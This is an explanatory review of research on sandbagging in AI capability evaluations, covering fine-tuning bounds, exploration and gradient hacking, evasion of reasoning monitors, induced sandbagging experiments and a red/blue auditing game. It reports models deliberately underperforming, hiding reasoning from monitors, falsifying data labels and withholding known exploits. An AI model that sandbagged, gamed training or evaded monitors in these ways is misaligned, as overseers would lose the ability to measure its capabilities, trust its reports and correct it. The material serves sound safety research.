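Let *d* be the level of the demonstrations, *i* the level the model reaches when it imitates them as well as it can, and *t* its score after training. The rule is then *t* ≥ min(*d*, *i*). To learn about the model's capability *c* before training, the evaluator must also assume that a model that can perform at some level can imitate demonstrations up to that level, so *i* ≥ min(*c*, *d*). Together these give *t* ≥ min(*c*, *d*).

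If the trained model stays below its teachers (*t* < *d*), then *c* ≤ *t*. For example, if the grandmasters are rated 2500 and the trained model plays at 2200, it was not hiding any ability above 2200. Shlegeris and Stastny conclude more cautiously that its true strength was probably below grandmaster level, which is still an upper bound. Their caution is sensible because both premises hold only approximately.

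If the trained model equals its teachers (*t* = *d*), the inequality holds for any value of *c*. A model that plays at 2500 after being trained to play like a grandmaster might have been superhuman all along, because the training gave it no reason to play any better.

For a dangerous-capability test, the demonstrations should therefore be at least as good as the threshold *T*. Any trained score below *T* is then also below *d*, so it is an upper bound on the capability. With weaker demonstrations, the evaluator gets an upper bound only if the model fails to match them. For example, if a developer trains a model on students' solutions to hacking exercises and the model then does as well as the students, the developer has not ruled out expert skill.

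The bound may also be too high, because training can teach a model things it didn't know. Such a bound is still safe to rely on, but Roger worries that a developer could treat a safe model as dangerous, which matters when people are weighing the risks and benefits of releasing it. He recommends testing a version with a little extra training in the dangerous skill and deploying the version without that training.

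### Clymer's three claims

The demonstration rule assumes that training works as intended. Clymer, in the Redwood Research post on when elicitation bounds risk, breaks this assumption into three claims, all of which have to be true if a developer cannot show in some other way that sandbagging is unlikely:

1. If the model would sandbag on the test tasks, it would also sandbag on the training tasks.
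2. The training signal punishes the sandbagging.
3. Where the signal punishes sandbagging, training removes it.

There is a good basic case for each. If a developer splits a large pool of tasks at random, any sandbagging will probably turn up in both parts or in neither. Training on good demonstrations penalises a model for answering worse than the demonstrator did. On removal, Clymer describes sandbagging as a line of reasoning in which the model notices the evaluation and concludes that it should do badly. Gradient descent can improve the model's performance by cutting out that reasoning. This probably wouldn't take many examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, like "do not refuse".

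### When sandbagging escapes training

The first claim can fail because the developer has too few tasks. Clymer imagines a developer who randomly splits ten dangerous tasks, one of which is colluding with another AI, into five for training and five for testing. A model can sandbag only on the collusion task and perform as well as it can on the other nine. The collusion task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, and then the model is never trained on the task it sandbags. A random split makes the two sets similar only when there are many tasks of each kind.

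A model may also be able to predict which areas its developer will train it on. Roger describes a model that expects tests of coding and mathematics, and knows that its developer has good solutions only for coding. It can try hard at coding and hold back in mathematics. The developer could prevent this by choosing at random which areas to train on, provided it could train on any of them.

Developers sometimes have a reason to train a model on different tasks from the ones they test it on. Clymer gives the example of evading safety tests by misbehaving only when the year 2024 appears in the prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this skill from examples, so success after direct training would be little evidence of what the model could do beforehand. Training on different tasks avoids teaching the skill but lets the model perform well in training and sandbag on the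 test.

Long answers create a further difference between training and testing, even when all the tasks come from one pool. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* (2024), a write-up of ideas by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, first considers a job that needs only one-token answers, such as sorting a billion items into categories. People label 1% of the items and train the model on those. Training quickly removes deliberate errors, so the model makes at most a few in the training set. Because the model can't tell training items from the others, this implies at most a few hundred deliberate errors across the whole billion.

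When a model is fine-tuned on long answers, it learns to predict each token of text that a person wrote, but in the test it has to continue its own text. Its imitation will contain mistakes that are easier to detect than to avoid. GPT-4, for instance, might often fail to write a function of exactly 100 lines, yet easily recognise that the result is the wrong length. Once the model detects such a mistake, it can infer that no person wrote the text, and therefore that it is not being trained, and sandbag for the rest of the answer. Fine-tuning is therefore more trustworthy for a multiple-choice test than for a long hacking exercise.

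To fix this, Greenblatt proposes letting the model start some of the training answers and having people continue them, in chunks too short for the model to tell who is writing. The model then can no longer treat its own mistakes as proof that training is over. Greenblatt suggests chunks of about 200 words for systems like the language models of 2024, and estimates that this would cost less than ten times as much as having people write the answers in full. Greenblatt also acknowledges that similar methods already existed in imitation learning research.

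### When the training signal is not good enough

The second claim is doubtful when the model is better at the task than the people training it. If no person can demonstrate the model's best performance, the model can match the demonstrations and hide the rest of its ability, as in the chess case where *t* = *d*. Training on human grades has a similar problem if the graders can't recognise the best answers. Clymer notes that people can partly compensate by spending a week on an action that the model produces in five minutes.

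A model doesn't need to be superhuman in general for this to happen. Clymer suggests that a model might recognise who owns an anonymous Twitter account from the writing style, then use that to convince another AI that it was not being tested. A person running a safety test in a hurry is unlikely to find such a fact, let alone demonstrate how to use it.

A model's best strategy may also be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts. A model that works best this way might do worse if it had to copy people. Shlegeris and Stastny describe a model that fails to imitate human hackers but could break into the same systems by dividing up the problem differently.

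This failure is more dangerous than the superhuman case. When a trained model equals its teachers, the evaluator can at least tell that the result is inconclusive. Here the trained model stays below its teachers, which looks like an upper bound, but its real capability is higher. The premise *i* ≥ min(*c*, *d*) fails because the model is good at the task but bad at imitating how people do it.

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, make this problem more common because it is too expensive to have people write that reasoning for them. *How will we do SFT on models with opaque reasoning?* (2026) considers future models that don't reason in readable language, whose reasoning people might have no way to demonstrate.

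### When punishment does not remove sandbagging

Even with a good training signal, training may not bring out the model's full capability. Clymer worries more about ordinary failures than about a model cleverly resisting gradient descent. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may be too few. If the model sandbags on only a tiny fraction of a large training set, its average performance barely drops, so training has little to correct. This matters when success on any one of those tasks would be dangerous.

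Training may be unable to bring out some abilities. Clymer imagines a model with a memory that it updates as it works, which lets it learn from experience over a month. The model might gain this ability by generalising from learning over a few days, without being trained on longer periods. Training such models over very long sequences is known to be unreliable, so a developer might be unable to train the model to display the ability, even though the model could use or hide it at will.

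A developer can solve some of these problems by spending money to collect more tasks and demonstrations and to mix human and AI text. But when nobody knows how to write demonstrations for a task, the developer has to use reinforcement learning.

### Exploration hacking

Exploration hacking works because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and training makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

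How reliably a model must avoid success depends on how many attempts training involves. Suppose there are a million. If the model succeeds by accident once in 10,000 attempts, there will be about 100 successes to reinforce, and reinforcing the first will make later ones more likely. If it succeeds only once in a billion attempts, the chance of even one success during training is about 0.1%.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines the behaviour by two conditions. On a significant part of the training tasks, the model almost never makes the attempts that the developer hopes to reinforce, and it has a latent ability to make them, which might show up under a different prompt or after a slight change to the weights. The second condition separates exploration hacking from plain inability, but an evaluator watching flat scores can't tell whether it is met. A subtler model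 could let its scores rise and then level off below its best, which would look like an ordinary training run reaching its limit.

To do this, a model has to understand that it is in training and that its attempts will change it. It must also be inclined to reason strategically, able to work out which attempts to avoid, willing to avoid them, and able to keep doing so throughout training. Jang and colleagues produced models that resisted reinforcement learning, but they did it by teaching the models specific strategies for underperforming.

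Shlegeris and Stastny give the example of a model that found an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system while learning from its source code. Its developer now rewards it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model wants to save the flaw for later and can reliably keep quiet about it, training will have no effect. Roger and a commenter on Carlsmith's post both describe an even harder case, in which AIs would use a secret password to start a rebellion. Revealing the password is a checkable task, because you could give a candidate to a copy of the model and watch for bad behaviour. But the model will practically never say the password by accident.

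These cases are easy for the model because it already knows the successful action, and that action is very different from its failures. A model that doesn't know what would succeed may stumble on a good attempt. When good and bad attempts are similar, rewarding a mediocre one may also make a better one more likely. In the blue banana example, a model that already knows a way into the computer could therefore conceal it fairly easily, while one that would have to find a way by trial and error might make progress without intending to.

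This is a particular problem for dangerous-capability tests, because they look for skills the model already has. Shlegeris and Stastny distinguish between a model that hides a skill it has and one that avoids learning a new skill. They aren't too concerned about the second case, because a model that doesn't know which actions earn high rewards will struggle to avoid them.

As one possible countermeasure, Hubinger suggests fine-tuning the model on whatever weak demonstrations people can provide, then using reinforcement learning to build on them. This should work as long as the model finds it hard to tell which tasks people can demonstrate, but sometimes it can tell easily. For example, a deceptive model that has to search its own workings for deception can reason that its developers would already have caught it if they knew how to demonstrate the search.

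Clymer proposes that people suggest a strategy, tell the model to try it, and check that it does. A second model could automate the suggestions, and a person would step in to write better actions whenever performance looked suspiciously poor. Developers could also let several models explore at once, so that one model's success becomes a demonstration for the others, or add random noise to a model to force it into mistakes.

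Shlegeris and Stastny also hope that demonstrations on some tasks will change the model's general decision about whether to sandbag. They worry that the model will learn to stop sandbagging only on the kinds of input for which demonstrations exist.

Most of these countermeasures work only if the model makes a mistake or humans know something about the winning strategy. With the hidden Linux flaw, neither may be true. Shlegeris and Stastny are highly uncertain how hard sandbagging will be to prevent, and pessimistic about getting a model to reveal secrets such as collusion signals. A failed reinforcement learning run is therefore better evidence that the model can't do the task when success would take many small improvements than when success depends on one secret the model could already know.

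### Gradient hacking

When the training data consists of demonstrations, the model can't keep good answers out of it. To resist training, it would have to interfere with how gradient descent changes its weights. Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) describes how this might work. The model checks whether its objective is still the one it wants to keep, and fails badly if it isn't. Gradient descent calculates the effect of changing each weight while the others stay fixed. Any small change to the objective would trigger the failure and worsen performance, so gradient descent leaves the objective unchanged. Training would probably remove the check if the model ever failed in this way, so the method depends on the failure never happening.

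That mechanism isn't quite enough to defeat a capability test, because the evaluator only needs good answers and doesn't need to change the model's objective. Gradient descent could leave the objective intact and build the reflex that Shlegeris and Stastny describe, in which the model answers accurately whatever its aims are. A gradient hacker would have to block this route and every other small change that improves its answers. Roger suggests one way it might try, which is to shape its own computation into something like a staircase, where small changes to the weights have no effect and gradient descent has no direction to follow toward better performance.

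Other researchers doubt that even the original mechanism would work. In a 2022 post also titled *Gradient hacking*, Ngo accepts that a model might steer its training to some extent, especially at points where a small push decides which way training goes. Ngo disagrees with Hubinger mainly about whether a model can create new local optima, which are settings of the weights from which every small change makes performance worse.

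Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would be very hard, because a model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its own thinking would affect its performance, then rearrange that thinking to change those effects. Clymer adds that developers might disrupt an attempt by injecting noise or training only parts of the model.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) supports this view with evidence from tamper resistance, the study of how to make models hard to modify. One method, TAR, directly searches for weights that will preserve a model's safety properties under later fine-tuning. Although the researchers control the data and the training procedure, several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently remove the protection. A gradient hacker can affect only its own outputs and internal representations, so it should find it even harder to resist fine-tuning.

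That is a reasonable argument about current models, but it relies on the failure of methods that may improve. The post notes that tamper resistance is usually added after the main training, whereas a gradient hacker might emerge earlier. It also limits its conclusion to supervised fine-tuning of roughly human-level systems. A commenter suggests that exploration hacking during an earlier round of reinforcement learning might leave a model in a state that later fine-tuning fails to correct.

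Hubinger names two designs that could make gradient hacking much easier. One gives the model a database where it can record commitments about how it will behave, and the other lets it modify its own weights. An evaluator can rule out both by checking how the developer built the system, without judging what the model intends.

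## The case that a model can be shown not to be holding back

Training a model on a task can be expensive and may still not reveal what the model is hiding. According to Clymer's post for Redwood Research, a developer who can show that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) is unlikely probably doesn't need to train the model on each dangerous task. The developer can instead prompt a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing, and use it for many tests.

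The developer lists every way the model might underperform and tries to rule each one out. Besides sandbagging, Clymer mentions a leftover aversion to causing harm and a habit of imitating people. A model with that habit, told to fool a detector, might write what a person would write instead of working out how to fool it. Ordinary helpful-only training should remove any tendency that appears across many tasks, including an aversion to harm if the developer mixes in some dangerous tasks. But a model might sandbag only on the few tasks that matter most, and training may not include those. The developer therefore needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely.

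### How unlikely it has to be

Let *q* be the chance that a model with the dangerous capability would fail the test on purpose. Suppose the evaluator initially puts the chance that the model has the capability at 20%. Suppose also that a capable model that tries fails by accident 10% of the time, and an incapable one always fails. A capable model then fails with probability *f* = *q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). After one failed test, the chance that the model is capable is 0.2*f* / (0.2*f* + 0.8).

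| *q* | Chance of capability after one failed test | After many failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | about 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

The last column assumes that accidents are independent but that a sandbagging model sandbags every time. Repeating the test therefore rules out bad luck but does not change *q*. At *q* = 0.5, no amount of further testing lowers the figure by more than about one percentage point, and at *q* = 1 the evaluator has learned nothing.

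To get below 5% after a single failure, the evaluator needs *q* to be under about 12%. To get below 1% after many failures, *q* has to be under about 4%, or about 1% if the evaluator had started at 50% instead of 20%. A general impression that the model is honest can't justify figures this small, so the evaluator needs stronger evidence that *q* is low.

### Three kinds of evidence

Clymer suggests that a developer could start by showing that the model can't work out how to sandbag. Most people would quickly see why they might sandbag. If a prison warden invited you to try to escape so he could see how clever you were, you probably wouldn't try very hard. In 2025, Clymer thought language models were only just becoming able to reason like this and probably couldn't do it reliably, but added that nobody had investigated the question rigorously.

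The developer could also compare the model's scores with earlier scaling trends, which show how scores rise as models get larger and train for longer. A sandbagging model might score noticeably below the trend. To avoid this, it would need a rough estimate of the score people expected, and the first models to try would probably misjudge it. However, many capabilities don't improve smoothly with scale, so a lower score than expected may mean little.

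Scaling trends are most reassuring about models that nobody expected to be dangerous, because a low score can follow the trend only if the trend predicted a low score.

The last kind of evidence is how the model's performance varies with task difficulty. Language models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a model looks suspicious if it fails at random or misses questions that much weaker models get right. Clymer cites work by van der Weij and colleagues as showing that such patterns can make sandbagging very easy to detect.

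The better a sandbagging model could fake a normal trend or profile, the less seeing one should lower *q*. If a sandbagging model would produce a normal profile half the time, and an honest model always would, a normal profile only halves the odds that the model is sandbagging.

### Sandbagging on few tasks or on many

Sandbagging also carries different risks depending on how widely a model does it. Failures on only a few tasks stand out against everything else the model does well. Underperforming on many tasks makes training more likely to remove the behaviour, even if nobody is looking for it.

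Clymer illustrates this with research work. A model that put an unusual number of bugs into especially important safety research would arouse suspicion. If it did badly at research in general, a large group of engineers would work to make it better, even if they suspected nothing, because weak research skills are a commercial problem.

The dilemma is weaker for skills where nobody knows how well a model should perform. For example, Clymer has no idea how well a model should be able to manipulate its own internal activations to fool a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect something like deception. A model could hide that skill completely without breaking any familiar pattern. Commercial pressure wouldn't help much either, since few customers want a model that can do this. Other dangerous capabilities are harder to hide the more they overlap with skills customers want.

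### Models told to underperform

Experiments from 2024 showed that models could underperform selectively. *Capability Elicitation and Sandbagging*, an online overview, describes two examples. A password-locked version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 imitated the much weaker 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reasonably well, and a model that Anthropic trained to sandbag on dangerous-capability tests dropped to 36.1% of its normal performance on them. Researchers trained both models to behave this way, so the results don't show whether models would be inclined to underperform without such training.

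Recent models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when told to. The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when Astra was the most capable model the company had broadly released. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sandbag on 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. For each question answered correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it, a separate model, the monitor, then checked the written reasoning behind the wrong answer for signs of sandbagging.

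When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first layer of the company's regular monitoring system read the whole transcript except the instruction to sandbag. It caught almost no sandbagging by either model on WMDP, and 2.1% of Astra's on the programming tasks when Astra was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

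Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they are evidence about its abilities. When OpenAI told it to sandbag and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, but didn't ask it to hide anything, it did not conceal what it was doing. In a less reassuring experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and, in some runs, added that a monitor could see only its reasoning. In those runs Astra wrote much less reasoning, and in some successful attacks none at all, although nobody had asked it to evade the monitor.

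### Models given a reason to underperform

A more informative experiment gives a model a motive to underperform and lets it choose whether to do so. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) tested how much the result depends on how the motive is presented. The models had access to a folder containing the questions and a document about the evaluation. In the control condition, the document said that a *low* score would trigger unlearning, a procedure that removes knowledge from a model. A short hand-written version threatened unlearning for a *high* score. An attacker model then rewrote this threat up to ten times, using the tested model's results as feedback, to push accuracy as low as possible.

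| Model and test | Control | Hand-written threat | Optimised threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science and technology questions | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, programming | 87.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, programming | 86.6% | 86.0% | 0.0% |

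An evaluator would have estimated GPT-4o-mini's *q* for arithmetic as near zero using only the hand-written threat, but near one using the optimised threat. A model's *q* is therefore not fixed, and an evaluator cannot measure it once and apply it to every test.

Whether the models were acting strategically is less clear. At least one of the optimised documents included an instruction, in capital letters, not to exceed 10% accuracy, and a model that obeys it is following instructions. Chaudhary replies that the hand-written threat also included a limit and had almost no effect, and that the models' reasoning was about protecting their abilities. When Chaudhary replaced that reasoning with the model's own reasoning from the control condition, the right answer returned in 2,402 of 2,419 cases. This is good evidence that the reasoning produced the wrong answers, but it doesn't show why the model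 reasoned that way. Only three of the 2,419 cases involved sandbagging that left no trace in the reasoning, although Chaudhary stresses this kind of sandbagging in the abstract.

The models were also clumsy. GPT-4o-mini scored 4% on arithmetic, far below the roughly 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so anyone could see that it knew the answers. On the science questions, it usually planned to give a wrong answer and then gave the right one anyway. All three models are old, and their mistakes are weak evidence of what newer ones would do.

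*Propensities Please*, from October 2026, used a newer model, Kimi K2.6, and examined whether it believed the threat. A model that suspects a trick may answer honestly for that reason alone, so a prompt that fails to produce sandbagging proves little. The researchers therefore trained the model on their invented documents to make the threat believable. They compared its behaviour before and after this training, with and without a note that presented each question as part of the test and told the model it had already reached the maximum safe number of right answers.

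A wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if the same model had answered that question correctly without the note, and if another model that read the transcript judged the error deliberate. The training raised the sandbagging rate from 43% to 96%. Without the note, the model never sandbagged. Before the training, it expressed doubt about the note in about half of its attempts and usually answered those questions properly. Afterwards, it almost never expressed doubt. On six variants of the prompt with different details, the rate also rose, from 47% to 86%.

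These figures are not estimates of *q* for Kimi K2.6, because the system prompt told the model to score low enough on dangerous-capability tests to avoid being judged dangerous, and not to reveal that it was doing so. The researchers had first looked for a model that would fake good behaviour without such instructions. They tested 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios that threatened the model or its developer, and none faked it reliably. They mostly either behaved honestly or misbehaved while openly recognising the test.

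The method could still help an evaluator estimate *q*. Suppose the evaluator starts at *q* = 0.5, and the documents would expose 80% of the models that are disposed to sandbag. If the model under test shows no change, *q* falls to about 17%, and the chance of a dangerous capability after one failed test falls from 12% to about 6%. But nobody knows what that percentage would be for models that developed the disposition by themselves. *Propensities Please* warns that a null result doesn't show that the propensity is absent, since the model may not have believed the documents or may not have cared about the consequences they described.

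### Models left to themselves

Developers and government institutes also look for models that sandbag without being told to. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that a model might do this to avoid scrutiny or retraining. An Anthropic system card has a section on potential sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations. The British government's AI Security Institute tests for sandbagging as one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

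For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 1,000 test transcripts and grade each from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. *Sandbagging*, an online summary of that review, reports that 403 transcripts came from the final model and 597 from a helpful-only version, which Anthropic used for the biological tasks because refusals are more common on those tasks.

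A review like this is good at finding refusals and careless sandbagging, but it is less useful against a model that makes its failures look like ordinary mistakes. OpenAI's monitor also read whole transcripts, and it missed nearly all the sandbagging on WMDP, even though Astra and Sol had been told to sandbag. A clean set of transcripts can therefore lower *q* only modestly for a model as capable as those two.

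The UK's AI Security Institute also placed Astra in a simulated AI company and gave it safety research to do. The system card reports that the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging the work unprompted. Deliberately poor safety research would be a form of sandbagging, so the finding is relevant, but the institute tested only a narrow range of behaviour and cautions that a model may act differently outside a simulation. However, Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is very worried that the model is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. This is one researcher's suspicion and not a measurement, but he is in a position to see the model's work.

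### The regress

The claim that a model cannot sandbag is a claim that it lacks a capability. A developer can test for that capability, but a model that can sandbag could score low on this test on purpose. To trust a low score, the developer would need to know that the model wasn't sandbagging on the test, which raises the same question again. Clymer notes the same recursive problem with gradient hacking, where a developer who wants to know whether a model can resist training first has to get it to show that it can.

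In a small example from the system card, Sol did not sandbag on the programming tasks even when told to. It may have been unable to underperform convincingly on that kind of work, or it may have not followed the instruction for some other reason. The score is the same in either case, so the result alone doesn't establish an inability, though there is no particular reason to think that Sol was hiding anything.

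OpenAI relies on a similar inference about Astra. It asked the model to solve hard maths problems secretly while writing software, and a monitor that could see everything caught it every time. The company takes this as evidence that Astra can't hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review of the system card, lists this supposed inability among the claims that seem unjustified. The criticism is reasonable, because the monitor's success shows only what Astra did when asked to hide its reasoning, and a strategic agent might prefer to fail that test.

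The regress also applies to the other two kinds of evidence. A normal scaling trend and a normal profile are reassuring only if the model couldn't have produced them deliberately, and that is another claim about what the model cannot do.

One reply is that a developer can put an upper bound on a model's ability to sandbag without testing for it directly. To sandbag well, a model has to predict how a weaker model would answer, recognise what kind of test it is taking, and plan without revealing the plan. These skills are useful for ordinary work, so a model hiding them would have to do worse at much else, and would face the dilemma between underperforming on few tasks and on many. For example, an evaluator can test how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any reasoning. A model that does badly on many ordinary problems of this kind, with no sign that anything depends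 on the result, probably can't do very elaborate planning without writing it out. This isn't proof, but it doesn't require the model to be honest about sandbagging in particular.

Another reply to the regress starts from weaker predecessors. Some early models were plainly too limited to plan a deception, so their poor results on tests of sandbagging skill were genuine. Those results provide the firm starting point that the regress seemed to rule out. If the next model can be only slightly better, the developer can add a margin for the improvement and conclude that it can't sandbag either. The developer can then trust that model's results and repeat the argument for the model after it.

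However, the chain holds only while the improvement from one model to the next is smaller than the distance to the level at which sandbagging becomes possible. The change from Sol to Astra was large:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging on WMDP that the reasoning monitor caught, when the model was told to evade it | nearly 100% | under 11% |
| Success at following instructions about its own reasoning, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
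| Length of maths problem it solves half the time without written reasoning, as measured by the AI Security Institute | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A developer who had tested Sol, added a modest margin and declared that Astra couldn't sandbag covertly would have been wrong. (The institute warns that the last figure for Astra may be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.)

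Developers could take smaller steps by testing several versions of a model during training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew particularly during reinforcement learning, so testing intermediate versions might have revealed the change as it happened. The first version able to sandbag would probably do it badly, and evaluators would have a recent, trustworthy result to compare it with. This seems to be the best form of the reply, but it requires frequent testing and could still fail if the ability appeared suddenly.

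No version of the reply helps once a model can sandbag without being detected. Astra has already shown that it can sandbag on request and avoid detection by monitors. For a model like this, only evidence that it isn't inclined to sandbag can justify a low *q*, and a model can hide its inclinations as well as its capabilities.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran into this problem when it tested Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across all of Apollo's tests, though, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to the system card, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, given this awareness and the short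 time Apollo had for testing.

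## Whether evaluators can tell a hidden strong model from a weak one

A developer that can't show that a model is inclined to try may still hope to notice when the model isn't trying. The imitation argument rules this out only if a strong model imitates a weak one perfectly. In practice, detection depends on how well a real agent imitates a weak model and whether evaluators can spot the flaws.

The most thorough test of this to date is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a December 2025 paper by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic.

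### Five models and a blinded team

A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of the models sandbagged, scoring lower on at least one test than they could have, and three were benign. A blue team of about the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests, without knowing what the red team had done to the models.

Both sandbaggers were password-locked, and the rules required each to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the public model it came from. To mislead the blue team, the red team could also give any model odd behaviors that didn't affect its scores.

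For comparison, the blue team had one small model it knew to be benign, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team was not allowed to compare the five models with each other or work out which public models they came from. To win, it had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for all three benign models, and support this with evidence that a referee found clear.

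The tests covered multi-step reasoning, programming, expert-level science questions, hacking challenges that required software tools, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The table shows the blue team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it did | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests, answering much as the small trusted model would | 25% | 96% |
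| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking challenges; overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with the same odd habits as Oak | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

### The first phase: reading, prompting and probing

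In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, prompt the models and inspect their activations, but could not train them. It classified only Oak correctly, whereas calling every model benign would have got three right.

The blue team suspected all three benign models and said only Cedar should be deployed. The team's percentages probably overstate its confidence, because it needed to put at least 90% on each sandbagger to win, but its ranking was still badly wrong.

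Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model. One question listed a clarinet, a couch, a flute, four chairs, five trombones and several other instruments, and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, Cedar gave the correct answer, 11. Without it, Cedar excluded the chairs but listed the trombones as a single item, and answered 8. The trusted model made the same mistake with the trombones and answered 6. Cedar's wrong answer contains no hint that it could have done better. The red team had never trained Cedar on this test.

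The benign models often looked suspicious. When Baobab scored 49.9% on the science questions, an AI agent reading transcripts for the blue team suggested that Baobab might be aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. The blue team also became suspicious of Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was a copy of the team's trusted model, but the team had expected it to be more capable than that model, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for pretence.

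The blue team based most of its verdicts in this phase on prompting. It gave the models solved examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. The team hoped that sandbagging models would show unusually large gains. But benign models also gained, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task, and Cedar gained less than Yew. The trusted model was a poor baseline because different benign models responded to different prompts.

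Prompting did improve Oak's score on the hacking challenges, by 8 points. Oak also kept making failed calls to its software tools. The trusted model made similar errors, so the failures alone were not enough to show sandbagging. Based on both the failures and the gain, the team estimated a 75% chance that Oak was sandbagging on that test.

The blue team also questioned the models, tried to jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their training), and had them write the instructions they expected to receive, but Cedar and Oak incriminated themselves no more often than the benign models. Even a confession would have been weak evidence. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B on which the red team had based both Cedar and Oak. The ordinary model falsely answered yes to three, including one about whether its training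 had taught it to imitate a weaker model on evaluations.

The best evidence in this phase came from probes on the models' internal activations. The blue team had each model pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, and trained probes to tell the two apart. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, more consistently than any other model's. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's scores were significantly lower when it had the password.

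The blue team had this evidence but didn't trust it enough to act on it. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes on Baobab, which was benign. Maple looked deceptive too, because the team had compared its scores with too small a sample of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the probes didn't respond even when the team told the model to underperform, so the team sensibly ignored them. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception even in the Cedar results, since the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered.

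### The second phase: training on one example

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct solutions written by a Claude model, though it usually used just one. For each model and test, the team chose a solution to a task the model had struggled with, trained the model on that solution repeatedly, and kept the version that scored best. The team reasoned that a single example would teach an honest model little but might stop a sandbagging model from holding back.

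This worked on Cedar. Its scores rose most on the tests where it had been hiding the most, and they always exceeded its scores with the password. The blue team raised its estimate that Cedar was hiding ability from 25% to 96%. It also lowered its estimates for Maple and Oak to 49%, just under the 50% line, which was correct for Maple but not for Oak. It was then right about two of the five models, no better than if it had suspected all of them.

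The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to train any model on a solved hacking challenge. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, which they believe would have convinced the blue team. But the password raised Oak's score on those challenges by only 13 points. Evaluators who treated the gain from training as a measure of the hidden skill would have overestimated that skill nearly threefold.

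Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions after training on one example, so the blue team remained suspicious of it, and the trusted model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test. Neither had been deliberately underperforming, but a model can fall short of its best for ordinary reasons, and nobody had fully elicited these models before the game. The gains in tic-tac-toe were especially uninformative because the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could get near-perfect results by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

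If training has brought out everything a model can do, an evaluator can use the higher score as an upper bound without knowing whether the model had been sandbagging or just needed an example. The researchers therefore recommend this kind of training for dangerous-capability tests, but consider it an unreliable way to identify sandbaggers. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

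### Why training on other tasks failed

The blue team also trained models on one test and checked whether they improved on others. It hoped that a model that stopped sandbagging on one test would stop on the others too, while an honest model would improve only on the test it had trained on.

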